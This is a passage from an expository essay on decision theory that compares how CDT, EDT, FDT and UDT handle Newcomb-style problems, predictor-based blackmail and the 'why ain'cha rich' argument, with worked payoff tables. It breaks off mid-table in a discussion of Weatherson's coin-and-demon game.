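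Schwarz's counterexample is Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. This time a demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Her choice in Revenge is easy, since the demon wasn't forecasting it, and she should take both boxes. If the predictor and the demon are always right, the payoffs are:

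| | Would one-box in the original | Would two-box in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Faces Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let p be the probability of facing the original and r the probability of facing Revenge. A one-boxing disposition is worth more if

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × r > $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × r,

which means that r must be below 0.999 × p. If the two problems are equally likely, one-boxers average $500,500 and two-boxers $501,000. The gap exists because one-boxers leave $1,000 behind in the original, while everyone takes the visible $1,000 in Revenge.

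The threshold hardly changes if the predictor and the demon are both right 99% of the time. If the demon is right only 60% of the time, Revenge would have to be about 4.9 times as likely as the original problem for the two-boxing disposition to be better.

Schwarz finds Revenge no more or less far-fetched than Newcomb's problem, and doubts that anyone can say which they are more likely to face. He concludes that nobody can say which disposition is better without more information about the world. He also uses Revenge against FDT supporters' claim that FDT agents generally do better than CDT and EDT agents. FDT agents do worse in Revenge because they take one box in the original. Schwarz sees no reason to call Revenge less fair than the original, since both predictors reward people for having a certain disposition.

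This is a good objection to the claim that one-boxers do better in general, but it is less damaging to the idea of choosing the policy that is best by one's prior. A UDT agent takes one box in the original only if her prior makes r less than 0.999 × p. If her prior gives Revenge more weight than that, she takes both boxes in the original, while an EDT agent would take one. Her expected payoff under that prior is then higher than the EDT agent's.

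One commenter replies to Schwarz that situations like Newcomb's problem are more common than those like Newcomb's Revenge. People often judge someone's character before giving that person power over them, and those who would not abuse such trust receive more of it. The commenter compares this to Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, and says that people evil enough to stage Newcomb's Revenge are rare.

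Schwarz answers that the argument may rely on too simple a view of what people want. He agrees that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But they also care about other people, integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers. Someone who values keeping her word has a reason to pay the driver who rescued her, whichever decision theory she follows.

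If so, many everyday cases of trust provide little evidence about whether a one-boxing disposition benefits an agent, because CDT agents with ordinary human values would behave well in them too. The remaining cases are those in which someone lacks such values, or holds them too weakly to outweigh the gain from breaking her word. The commenter may still be right that these cases are more common than situations like Revenge. But some people reward the opposite disposition. A criminal gang, for example, might want recruits who would betray an outsider's trust. How often people meet each kind of predictor, and how much is at stake, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for agents who mostly deal with superhuman predictors.

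### Analysing a problem without its rivals

A participant in the discussion of *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* thinks it is legitimate to discuss counterfactual mugging without rival predictors, even if they can change the answer. On this view, thought experiments test particular features of decision theories, and the problem specifies that Omega is trustworthy to exclude other situations. If a realistic prior favoured Nomega over Omega, the right response would be to change the thought experiment.

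This is reasonable as long as everyone knows what the result means. If the prior includes no rival predictors, a UDT agent pays, which shows how UDT differs from theories that update. It doesn't show that a UDT agent with some other prior would pay, or that a person who meets such a predictor should. Demski suggests avoiding the ambiguity by making the prior part of the problem. In the usual statement, the coin has landed tails, and readers have to infer that the agent's prior should assign probability one half to heads and zero to Nomega.

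A real agent can't exclude rivals by stipulation. Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT works well in a Bayesian setting where the prior already contains every possibility, but that prior also contains Nomega and the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she is in, but a broader prior gives other possible worlds more ways to affect her decisions.

Demski considers having the agent update after a delay. At each moment, the agent would follow UDT with a prior updated on everything it had observed up to some earlier time, and that earlier time would keep advancing without limit. The agent would eventually stop giving weight to the lizards. It would also eventually stop paying an Omega that came back every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss, whereas an ordinary UDT agent would pay forever. Demski hopes that such an agent could still learn to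 pay an Omega that tossed a new coin each time.

Demski does not claim that rationality requires this. If the lizards or Nomega were real possibilities, an agent who came to ignore them would give up rewards, and her earlier self, judging by the original prior, might want to stop her from updating. Demski answers that the original prior may not deserve that much trust, since a "prior reason" is not the same as a good reason.

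Demski also suggests treating the agent's policy as a bargain between the possible worlds in her prior. In one example, the agent has $500 and Omega visits her five times, all based on a single coin toss. She chooses how often to pay to maximise the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails. Paying twice leaves her with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives $30,500 and $200, for a product of 6,100,000, and paying every time gives a product of zero. She therefore pays twice and then refuses, although paying all five times has the highest expected value. Demski hopes that such a bargain could also limit the influence of worlds like the lizards', which require large sacrifices in the others, but has not worked out how.

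## Predictors that do and do not respond to the stakes

We can calculate what each policy is worth from what each predictor does after each forecast, without knowing why Omega rewards people who would pay or why Nomega rewards people who would refuse. The same is true of the standard Newcomb's problem, where the values of $990,000 and $11,000 depend on the predictor's accuracy and its rule for filling the box. The predictor could therefore be a machine with no interest in the outcome.

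A predictor can also be a player with its own payoffs, in which case its rule for filling the box depends on those payoffs and may change with the stakes. Suppose the hidden prize rises from $1,000,000 to $10,000,000. A machine with a fixed rule still fills the box for everyone it expects to take one box, but a predictor who pays the prize with her own money may decide to leave it empty.

Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, places the first kind of problem in decision theory, which studies individuals in isolation, and the second in game theory, which studies people whose decisions depend on each other. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, cites the economist Robert Sugden, who warned against treating other players' actions as mere lotteries.

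A predictor that only follows a rule can still be dangerous. In Death in Damascus, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, an agent learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book based on perfect forecasts of where people will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also defends FDT.

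A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed, so whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks safer. On a proposal by the philosopher James Joyce, she settles on a probability d of staying at which the two look equally good:

(1 − d) × $1,000,000 = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This gives d = 0.5005. She flees almost half the time, which costs her about $500 on average and never saves her.

A predictor that minimised the agent's reward would also follow her to either city. But if someone offered her $2,000,000 for meeting Death, that predictor would stay away, whereas Death would still meet her.

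### Weber's game

Weber gives Newcomb's predictor, a "superior being", a payoff of its own. The game has three steps:

1. The being puts $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque box, out of the agent's sight. It announces that the box will hold the money if and only if she is certain to take only that box.
2. The agent chooses the probability with which she takes both boxes. She believes that with probability p, the being can then observe her strategy and change the contents.
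3. If the being can observe her strategy, it decides what the box will hold. Otherwise, the original contents stay.

The agent receives whatever is in the boxes she takes. The being has no interest in the money. It loses 1 if the final contents contradict its announcement and gets 0 otherwise.

Weber solves the game backwards. At step 3, the being avoids a loss by filling the box for an agent who is certain to take one box, and emptying it for anyone who takes both or randomises. Let x be the amount it put in the box at step 1. At step 2, a risk-neutral agent compares:

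One box: (1 − p) × x + p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × x + $1,000

The x terms cancel, so she takes one box if p is at least 0.001. The being knows p and can foresee her choice, so at step 1 it fills the box only if she will take one box. An agent with p = 0.002 gets $1,000,000, and one with p = 0.0005 gets $1,000. Weber proves that this is the only equilibrium in which the being doesn't rely on threats it would have no reason to carry out.

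In this equilibrium the being is always right, whatever p is, so the agent can't use its accuracy to decide what to do. Her decision depends on p, the chance that her choice causally affects the contents. A CDT agent takes one box when p is above 0.001, for the same reason that she does when there is more than a slight chance of a simulation. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted and left, so p is zero and Weber's agent takes both boxes. The game is therefore a better guide for someone who suspects a trick than for someone who accepts the problem as stated.

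### What the being wants and what the agent risks

Weber's result requires only that the being have a slight interest in correct predictions "in the absence of other pursuits". That last condition matters if the being pays the prize itself. Suppose it would give up at most w dollars to avoid a wrong prediction. If the agent takes one box and the being can still change the contents, filling the box costs it $1,000,000 and leaving it empty costs it w. If w is less than $1,000,000, it leaves the box empty. An agent who knows this takes both boxes, so the being can leave the box empty from the start, predict correctly every time, and never pay the prize.

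The agent's attitude to risk can prevent the being from always predicting correctly. If the box starts out empty, she can take both boxes for a certain $1,000, or take one and gamble that the being will change the contents. If the box starts out full, she can take one for a certain $1,000,000, or take both and gamble that the being will leave the contents alone. An agent who likes risk may prefer the gamble in both cases, which would make either forecast wrong unless the being gets a second move. If her utility is the square of the money, this happens when p, the chance of a second move, is between one in a million and about 0.2%.

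A cautious agent may prefer the certain amount in each case. If her utility is the square root of the money and p is between about 0.05% and 3.2%, she does whatever she thinks the being has predicted. Weber counts only the full box as an equilibrium here, but the empty box also seems to meet the paper's conditions, since neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. A being that preferred to save the money could choose the empty box.

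The being may also not know what the agent believes. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common among agents, it can fill the box for everyone and expect 99.9% of agents to take one box. Weber notes that this matches the predictor's record in the usual story. The being needs no predictive skill to achieve it. A two-boxer would leave with $1,001,000 unless the being were allowed to change the contents.

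Economists have found a similar structure in monetary policy, where the public is the predictor and has reasons of its own to forecast correctly. In an example of the philosopher John Broome's that Weber recounts, a government chooses whether to expand the money supply:

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third) |
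| Government does not expand | No change (second) | Recession (worst) |

Whatever the public forecasts, the government does better by expanding, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem does better by taking both boxes whatever the predictor has forecast. But if the public forecasts correctly, expanding leads to inflation and not expanding leads to no change, which the government prefers.

### A blackmailer with something to lose

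In the mechanical blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, the predictor's payoffs explain her rule. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and it stops only if the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the agent perfectly, and runs the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the blackmail letter. The program sends the letter automatically, and the agent has received it.

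In XOR blackmail, the agent's policy had no effect on the termites. Here it determines whether the danger exists at all:

| | Does the blackmailer start the program? | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Yes | $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | No | $0 |

CDT and EDT agents pay, because once the program is running they must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and targets them. Before the blackmailer made her forecast, either agent would have paid up to $1,000 to commit to refusing. An FDT agent refuses, because when she imagines refusing, she imagines that the letter never came. A UDT agent compares the losses in the table and also refuses.

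The blackmailer's rule makes sense because publication would hurt her too. If she thinks the agent will pay with probability q, starting the program is worthwhile for her when

q × $1,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,000,

which requires q to be just over 99.9%. An agent who unpredictably refuses once in 500 times is already too risky a target, because the blackmailer would expect to lose about $1,000 by threatening her. If publication cost the blackmailer only $1,000, she would start the program whenever q was above one half. If it cost her nothing, she could start it against everyone, and refusing would protect nobody.

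Forecasting errors have a similar effect. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer loses, so an FDT agent refuses even when the letter shows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This seems to be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

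### Blackmailers who start the program regardless

Now suppose that every agent meets one blackmailer, and that a share c of blackmailers start the program whatever they forecast. The others respond to perfect forecasts, as before. The expected losses are:

Policy of paying: $1,000

Policy of refusing: c × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy only if c is below 0.001. If 10,000 agents each meet a blackmailer and c is 0.0005, five of them meet one who ignores the forecast. The group loses $5,000,000 if everyone refuses and $10,000,000 if everyone pays. If c is 0.002, 20 agents meet such a blackmailer, and the group loses $20,000,000 if everyone refuses.

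With a demand D and damage L, the condition is c < D/L:

| Demand | Damage | Refusing is the better policy if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10% |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99% |

If the agent doesn't know c, only its average under her prior matters. A prior that puts probability 0.9995 on c = 0 and 0.0005 on c = 1 supports refusing as strongly as certainty that c is 0.0005.

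If responsive blackmailers wrongly threaten a refuser with probability e, she receives a letter with probability c + (1 − c) × e. This total has to be below D/L, so errors lower the limit on c, the proportion of unconditional blackmailers. With the original prizes and e = 0.0009, c has to be below about 1 in 10,000.

A blackmailer who ignores individual forecasts may still respond to how people behave in general. Suppose she can't predict what any one target will do, would lose $1,000 if the program published, and demands $1,000. She profits if more than half of her targets pay. A CDT agent who gets her letter pays, since one refusal won't make blackmail unprofitable. But suppose 60% of the targets use the same decision procedure as an FDT agent, and the rest always pay. If that procedure returns "refuse", only 40% pay, and a blackmailer who foresees this won't threaten anyone. The FDT agent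 therefore refuses, even though the blackmailer has made no forecast about that agent.

The threshold for c also gives a self-interested blackmailer a reason to commit to starting the program whatever the agent would do. If the agent sees this commitment before choosing a policy, she does best to pay. But if the agent first commits to refusing, the blackmailer does best to leave her alone. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose by consequences can end up racing to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. If the blackmailer and the agent both commit before learning what the other has done, the program publishes and each loses $1,000,000.

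### After the letter arrives

When the two kinds of blackmailer look alike, a letter means different things for payers and refusers. Everyone who would pay gets a letter, so for her the probability that the blackmailer is unconditional remains c. A refuser gets a letter only from an unconditional blackmailer. An EDT agent can make this inference, but it doesn't affect her choice, because the program is running whichever kind of blackmailer started it. The theories recommend:

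| | Kinds look alike, c below 0.001 | Kinds look alike, c above 0.001 | Letter from a responsive blackmailer | Letter from an unconditional blackmailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| EDT | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| UDT | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

The last two columns assume that the agent can tell the two kinds apart, perhaps because unconditional blackmailers use a recognisable letterhead. A policy then has a separate response to each kind of letter:

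| Policy | Expected loss at c = 0.0005 | Expected loss at c = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both kinds | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse both kinds | $500 | $2,000 |
| Pay only unconditional blackmailers | $0.50 | $2 |
| Pay only responsive blackmailers | $1,499.50 | $2,998 |

Paying only unconditional blackmailers is best for any c between 0 and 1. The agent loses $1,000 when she meets one, and nothing otherwise.

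This depends on a sign that responsive blackmailers can't copy. If they can print the same letterhead, they will foresee that the agent pays whoever uses it, and she will lose $1,000 to every blackmailer she meets. She must then choose one response for all blackmailers again.

Evidence about a blackmailer's type can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose that c is 0.0005, and that unconditional blackmailers are ten times as likely as responsive ones to make spelling mistakes, whatever the agent's policy. For an agent who would pay, a misspelt letter raises the probability that the blackmailer is unconditional to about 0.005. This is above the threshold of 0.001, so the best policy is to pay if the letter has spelling mistakes and refuse otherwise. A UDT agent can use this kind of evidence about who is threatening her. But she can't use the inference that any blackmailer who threatens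 a refuser must be unconditional, because that inference already assumes the policy she is evaluating.

### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz calls this refusal "insane". In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1 once. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant when someone is already blackmailing you: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The blackmailer in his example is extremely reliable but fallible, so even an FDT agent could find herself in this position. You are also certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future.

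One commenter replies that an FDT agent would pay a small enough demand if some blackmailers make their threats unconditionally. Schwarz agrees that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but points out that an FDT agent will still refuse to pay $1 to a sufficiently reliable one. Both are right. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than 1 in 100,000 refusers. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 1% of refusers, the agent would pay any demand below $1,000. Schwarz's objection doesn't apply to most blackmailers who are merely good at reading people.

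It does apply to a more extreme case by the forum writer omnizoid, which Heighn discusses in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. Each year, a blackmailer threatens one person, with a one in a googol (10^100) chance of picking someone who wouldn't give in. Refusing is the better policy for any ordinary demand, but someone who is threatened anyway and refuses will suffer the full damage.

Defenders of choosing policies reply that an agent gets the benefits of refusing only if she would also refuse in the rare case where the threat arrives. If she would pay after receiving a letter, an accurate blackmailer will treat her as a payer. At c = 0.0005, one refuser in 2,000 loses $1,000,000, and the other 1,999 save $1,000 each because they would have refused too.

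This explains why someone choosing a policy in advance should choose refusal. But it doesn't show that the unlucky refuser should still use those probabilities when she knows which case she is in. A UDT agent uses them by definition, while Schwarz denies that how a threat arose is relevant to the right response. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Another reply, which a reader quotes to Schwarz, is that "you" may be a hypothetical version of yourself, and that your decision determines whether you are real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reply is easier to defend if the blackmailer forecasts by simulating the agent reading the letter, since the reader may then be the simulation. But even this doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent will refuse:

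- If she expects to refuse, no real letter will ever reach her, so she must be the simulation. Paying would start the program and cost the real agent $1,000,000, so she refuses.
- If she expects to pay, she may be either. With equal chances, refusing gains 0.5 × $1,000 and loses 0.5 × $999,000, so she pays.

CDT allows both policies, and an agent who starts out expecting to pay has no reason to change.

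Schwarz prefers to explain the appeal of refusing by what people care about. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, so a CDT agent with that much pride refuses and is rarely threatened. In the mechanical blackmail problem, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. She behaves like an FDT agent when nearly all blackmailers respond to forecasts, but her pride doesn't depend on c. At c = 0.002, she still refuses and loses an average of $2,000, while an FDT agent pays and loses $1,000. She may think the extra $1,000 well spent, but someone designing an agent to protect their own money would not.

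### Predictors that ignore the agent

If c is 1, every blackmailer starts the program regardless of what the agent would do. The probability of a threat is then the same under every policy, and all four theories recommend paying. An agent that refuses loses $1,000,000 without deterring any blackmailer.

They also agree in Newcomb's problem if a fair coin determines whether the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, whether the agent compares acts or policies. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT, EDT and FDT agree when the only events that correlate with the agent's action are those it causes.

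A predictor that ignores the agent can fail this condition. Neal's impersonal predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, but EDT and CDT still disagree if the agent treats her own choice as evidence of what most people do. If a coin flip determines the prediction instead, the two theories agree, because her choice is not evidence of how the coin landed.

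## Whether agents given different opportunities can be compared fairly

When an accurate predictor rather than a coin flip determines what is in the opaque box, one-boxers end up much richer than two-boxers. One-boxers have long taken this as a sign that they choose better, and taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### The argument from riches

The philosopher Arif Ahmed endorses the argument in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Price and Ahmed, in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), had already defended it, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in steps, roughly as follows:

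1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers receive more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.
5. It is rational to choose the option that everyone knows will do better on average, so it is rational to take one box.

A two-boxer can accept the first two steps, so the dispute is about the last one. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that if "do better" means having a higher expected return given the choice, the last step assumes that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposedly that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

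Causal decision theorists explain one-boxers' greater winnings differently. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good predictor who pays well for irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Lewis calls irrationality "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one.

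Lewis would have liked one-boxers to accept this moral too, as a general truth about predictors, but he decided that they don't have to. Suppose a predictor announces that it will fill the opaque box for anyone it expects to make whichever choice EDT rejects. There are three possibilities:

- If EDT rejects one-boxing, the predictor fills the box only for one-boxers. One-boxing then has the higher expected value, so EDT recommends it.
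- If EDT rejects two-boxing, the predictor fills the box only for two-boxers, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT rejects neither, the predictor never fills the box. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT does reject one-boxing.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no predictor could convincingly announce this policy. An EDT agent can therefore never be sure, when she chooses, that the riches go with the choice her theory rejects, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be. Lewis called the result a standoff.

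### Bluecomb

Wells supports the causalist reply with a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but nobody predicts the agent's choice. Instead, a reliable observer looked at the agent the day before and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, faces this problem every month and takes only the opaque box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue usually gets $1,000,000 and Green usually gets $1,000, yet Blue forgoes an extra $1,000 each month, while Green could not have done better.

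Nobody would infer from Blue's wealth that one-boxing is rational here. Even an EDT agent takes both boxes, because she already knows her eye colour and her choice is no further evidence about what the opaque box contains.

Wells then describes Newcomb's problem so that it looks like Blue's case. The predictor scans the agent's brain for a property E, which is common among one-boxers and rare among two-boxers, and fills the box for people who have it. One-boxers are rich because they tend to have E, just as Blue is rich because of her eyes. Wells concludes that differences in wealth support a decision theory only if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed.

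How close the analogy is depends on what E is. Suppose an experimenter assigns decision rules to people at random before the observer or the predictor examines them, as in the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues' analysis suggests. In Bluecomb, the assigned rule doesn't change anyone's eye color. If half the participants have blue eyes and the observer never errs, one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average far more than two-boxers.

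Whether a new rule changes E depends on what E is. If E is a trait people have from birth that merely correlates with a preference for one-boxing, a new rule leaves it unchanged, and Newcomb's problem is like Bluecomb. Neal's predictor, which sorts people into categories, could work this way. But if E is the part of the brain that carries out the agent's decision procedure, a new rule changes E, and eye colour is a poor comparison.

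Wells can accept this difference, because his claim concerns what the agent can affect when she chooses, and by then neither her eyes nor the forecast can change. The experiment shows that one-boxing is the better rule to have before the forecast. Schwarz says in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021) that everyone agrees about that, but that the agent in Newcomb's problem has no choice to make at that stage.

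### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells wanted a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents still end up poorer. Letting people look inside the opaque box before they choose doesn't achieve this. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. But if the fee is small, she still ends up far richer than a CDT agent who looks for free.

In Wells's problem, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss, there is only one box:

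1. A fair coin determines its contents, which are a cheque for $6,000 on heads and an invoice for $4,000 on tails.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and it forecast "free", and turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and it forecast "buy". In the other two cases, it tosses another fair coin to set the light.
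4. The agent either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to choose without seeing it.
5. She buys the box or takes it for free.

Buying looks pointless, since the agent gets the same box either way. The contents are worth $1,000 on average, so the average return from any way of playing is

$1,000 − $2,000 × P(pays the fee) − $3,000 × P(buys the box).

A CDT agent looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because buying can't change what is inside. She gains $6,000 half the time and loses $4,000 the other half, for an average gain of $1,000.

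An EDT agent who had seen the light would buy the box. To see why, suppose the forecasts are always right, and compare 1,000 people who would buy the box after looking with 1,000 who would take it for free:

| | See the light on | See the light off | Average for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 250 people, all with cheques: +$3,000 each | 750 people, 250 with cheques: −$3,667 on average | −$2,000 |
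| Take for free | 750 people, 500 with cheques: +$2,667 on average | 250 people, none with cheques: −$4,000 each | +$1,000 |

Buyers do better on average than non-buyers, both among people who see the light on and among those who see it off. In both groups, the probability of a cheque is 33⅓ percentage points higher given that the agent buys. An agent is $10,000 better off with the cheque than with the invoice, so an EDT agent values this difference in probability at $3,333, which is more than the $3,000 price.

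She can foresee this before she looks. The probability of a cheque at that point is one half whatever she later does, so she expects to lose $2,000 if she looks and then buys. If she pays the $2,000 fee to stay ignorant, nothing she learns will lead her to buy, and she takes the box for free. Including the fee, she gains $4,000 half the time and loses $6,000 the other half, for an average loss of $1,000, so she pays it.

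The argument doesn't depend on perfect forecasts. With a 99% accurate predictor, Wells puts the value of buying at about $2,900 when the light is on, and the value of taking the box for free at about $2,700. When the light is off, the values are about −$3,700 and −$3,900.

Buyers do better in both columns of the table only because of how the predictor sorts people into the columns. It never shows a lit light to a buyer with an invoice, or an unlit light to someone who has a cheque and takes the box for free. The agent's policy affects what she sees, as it did for John and his red lights, but not how much money there is.

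Wells considers the defence that EDT agents lose money only because they can't bind themselves to take the box for free after looking. He replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, and a shared inability can't explain why EDT agents are poorer.

Wells takes the example to refute EDT, but it doesn't favor CDT over every rival. FDT and UDT agents would also look at the light and take the box for free, because no output of their procedure affects the coin. The example is consistent with Lewis's proof, since the predictor doesn't reward either choice.

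### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed answers Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which EDT's followers have the same opportunities as CDT's and end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example could stand for any of four decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, although they typically have better opportunities for money. He also offers a case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's and end up worse off.

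As Weatherson summarises Ahmed's objection, the two agents are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. One knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light and the other knows that she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about something that matters to the decision.

The arithmetic supports Ahmed for single choices. A CDT agent who expected to buy the box after looking would pay the fee too. After looking, buyers do better than non-buyers who see the same light. So an EDT agent does no worse on average at either stage than a CDT agent with the same information. The $2,000 gap appears only if we follow each agent through the whole problem.

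Price and Ahmed had raised a similar objection to an earlier example by Frank Arntzenius. In that example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. A perfect predictor first tells her whether her bet will win. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. Arntzenius concluded that she loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

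Price and Ahmed reply that this averages over the wrong group, because among people who have heard the same prediction, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Wells accepts that the example fails, and adds that a CDT agent wouldn't always bet on the Yankees anyway. If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she concludes that the Red Sox will win and wants to bet on them instead. Newcomb Coin Toss avoids this second problem, because taking the box for free is better whatever the box holds.

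Weatherson doubts that Ahmed's objection helps EDT. In the standard Newcomb problem, a CDT agent thinks the opaque box is empty and an EDT agent thinks it is full. If differences in what agents believe about their own choices make a comparison unfair, they also undermine the argument for one-boxing.

This seems right about agents who know which theory they follow. Ahmed could instead address the argument to someone who has not made up her mind and so has the same information whichever box she ends up taking. But if she were also undecided about Wells's problem, she could see in advance that following CDT throughout would earn her $2,000 more than following EDT. Even by EDT's standards, she should then commit to CDT for that problem, if she can.

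### When two people face the same choice

Schwarz thinks these disputes are really about which choices count as the same. People who fly first class are mostly rich, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. A comparison of wealth is relevant only between people who faced the same choice, and each side has its own idea of what that means:

| Two people face the same choice if | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
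|---|---|---|
| They have the same information (Ahmed) | One-boxers are richer | Two-boxers are $1,000 richer |
| Everything outside their control is the same (Schwarz) | Two-boxers are $1,000 richer | Two-boxers are $1,000 richer |
| They face the same rules, whatever they see (FDT) | One-boxers are richer | One-boxers are richer |

Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own standard. He thinks the others have none for theirs either, and concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

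Newcomb Coin Toss is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The EDT agent ends up poorer by Schwarz's standard, because she pays a fee that can't change the contents of the box. She also ends up poorer if we compare agents under the same rules. She avoids this result only if we compare agents who have the same information at each stage. The example is better evidence against EDT than the standard problem is against CDT.

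Giving one-boxers and two-boxers the same boxes equalises their opportunities, but the predictor is then reliable about only one of them. Gallow explores this comparison in *Riches and Rationality* through a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. If the predictor is 90% accurate, a two-boxer finds the opaque box full one time in ten. A one-boxer facing those same boxes would average $100,000, against the two-boxer's $101,000, but the predictor would be wrong about the one-boxer nine times out of ten.

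This method also rules out every option in some problems. In one of Gallow's games, the agent chooses a black or a white door, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects her not to choose. If she tends to choose black, she wins an average of $20 and would have averaged $80 by choosing white. If she tends to choose white, she also wins an average of $20 and would have averaged $80 by choosing black.

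The two-boxer in the dialogue then stops trying to equalise opportunities and proposes comparing how much money each choice wastes. For the boxes or doors that people who make a given choice tend to face, she subtracts what they receive from what they would have received by choosing the alternative. One-boxers lose $1,000, while two-boxers gain $1,000 (a loss of −$1,000). People lose $60 whichever door they choose, so both doors are acceptable by her measure.

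Followers of this rule can end up poorer even in a simple problem. Suppose envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected the agent to choose Y, and is empty otherwise. The results are:

| | Average received | Average from the other envelope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Choose Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

The rule recommends X, although people who choose Y get twice as much. Gallow's two-boxer accepts this result because those who choose Y have more money available and waste more of it. Anyone who finds that answer unsatisfying has some sympathy with the argument from riches.

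### A payoff that neither theory considers

Weatherson describes a game in which Gallow's version of CDT makes people richer than EDT does. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has accurately forecast her strategy guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess correctly. If it can't learn anything from her announcement, or the announcement surprises it, it guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

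| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every theory recommends Up. On tails, her expected payoff depends on what the demon forecast she would say on tails:

| | Demon forecast Up | Demon forecast Down |
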